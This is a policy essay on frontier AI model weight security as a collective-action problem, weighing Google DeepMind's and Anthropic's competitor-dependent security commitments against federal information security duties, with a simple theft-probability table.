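Strong security at one company does little good if a thief can take an equally capable model from another. Google DeepMind calls the safety and security of leading models a global public good, and believes its recommended security levels will have "limited social utility" unless every leading developer adopts them. It reasons similarly that releasing a new model adds less risk if the public can already use a similar one with few safeguards.

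Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said in its July policy that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

Some simple arithmetic shows how strong the argument is. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, each has a 20 percent chance of losing its weights in a year, and the thefts are independent:

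| Security | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| Each developer has a 20 percent chance of theft | 67 percent |
| One developer cuts its chance to 2 percent | 60 percent |
| All five cut their chances to 2 percent | 10 percent |

A large improvement by one developer reduces the shared risk by only seven percentage points. If any of the five developers had published its weights, the improvement would not reduce the shared risk at all. Google DeepMind and Anthropic are right that the greatest benefit comes when developers act together.

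But every developer can use this argument to justify doing nothing, and if they all do, the chance stays at 67 percent. Google DeepMind's exception for security that matches its competitors' makes this easier.

The argument is also weakest when security matters most, which is when only one developer has a dangerous ability. In that case, cutting that developer's risk from 20 percent to 2 percent lowers the overall risk by the same amount. Leading companies are likely to be in that position for at least a short time after a breakthrough. The argument has little to do with tampering either, because a backdoor in one company's model can harm its customers no matter how badly its competitors protect theirs.

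Anthropic has tried to limit how it uses the argument. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If it justifies continuing despite a high industry-wide risk partly by pointing to its competitors' behavior, it must explain what it knows about their models and safeguards and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also explain what benefits it expects and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

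It has also made three promises that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its research threshold, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon match it | Delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
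| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These two promises are more demanding than a promise to be no worse than the competition. The first covers the case where Anthropic's own security matters most. However, Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Companies keep much of their security secret, so the "strong evidence" that the second promise requires may never appear. The second promise also does not apply if one competitor is careless.

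Federal agencies have much less room for this kind of reasoning. The law requires each agency to apply a minimum set of controls, and an agency must protect its medical records even if another agency has lost similar ones. An agency can stop trying to keep information secret once it is public, much as a developer can after someone publishes an equivalent model. But that exception covers only information that is already public, while Google DeepMind's can depend on how well other companies secure models that are still private.

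Federal duties to protect information can also follow it from one organization to another. Ross and Pillitteri start from the principle that controlled information has the same value whether an agency or a contractor holds it, so both should protect it consistently. No equivalent rule requires AI developers to consistently protect models with the same dangerous abilities.

A binding duty does not guarantee good security, as the OPM breach and poor results in later audits show. Agencies don't lose customers to each other when they spend more on security, so they have less reason than AI companies to wait for others to act. A common minimum would reduce the competitive disadvantage of strong protection for AI companies, but it would be less useful if regulators set it at the level the least careful company already met.

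Even perfect impact ratings would not solve this problem, because they would bind only the organizations required to use them. The federal security law covers agencies and organizations that handle information or run systems for them, but not most of the work AI developers do for themselves. Congress could extend similar duties to every leading developer in the United States, but a thief could still target a company abroad. Anthropic wants countries to agree on standards of evidence so that they do not compete by weakening their rules. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that safety discussions had gained little traction in the US federal government, which was giving more weight to competitiveness and economic growth.
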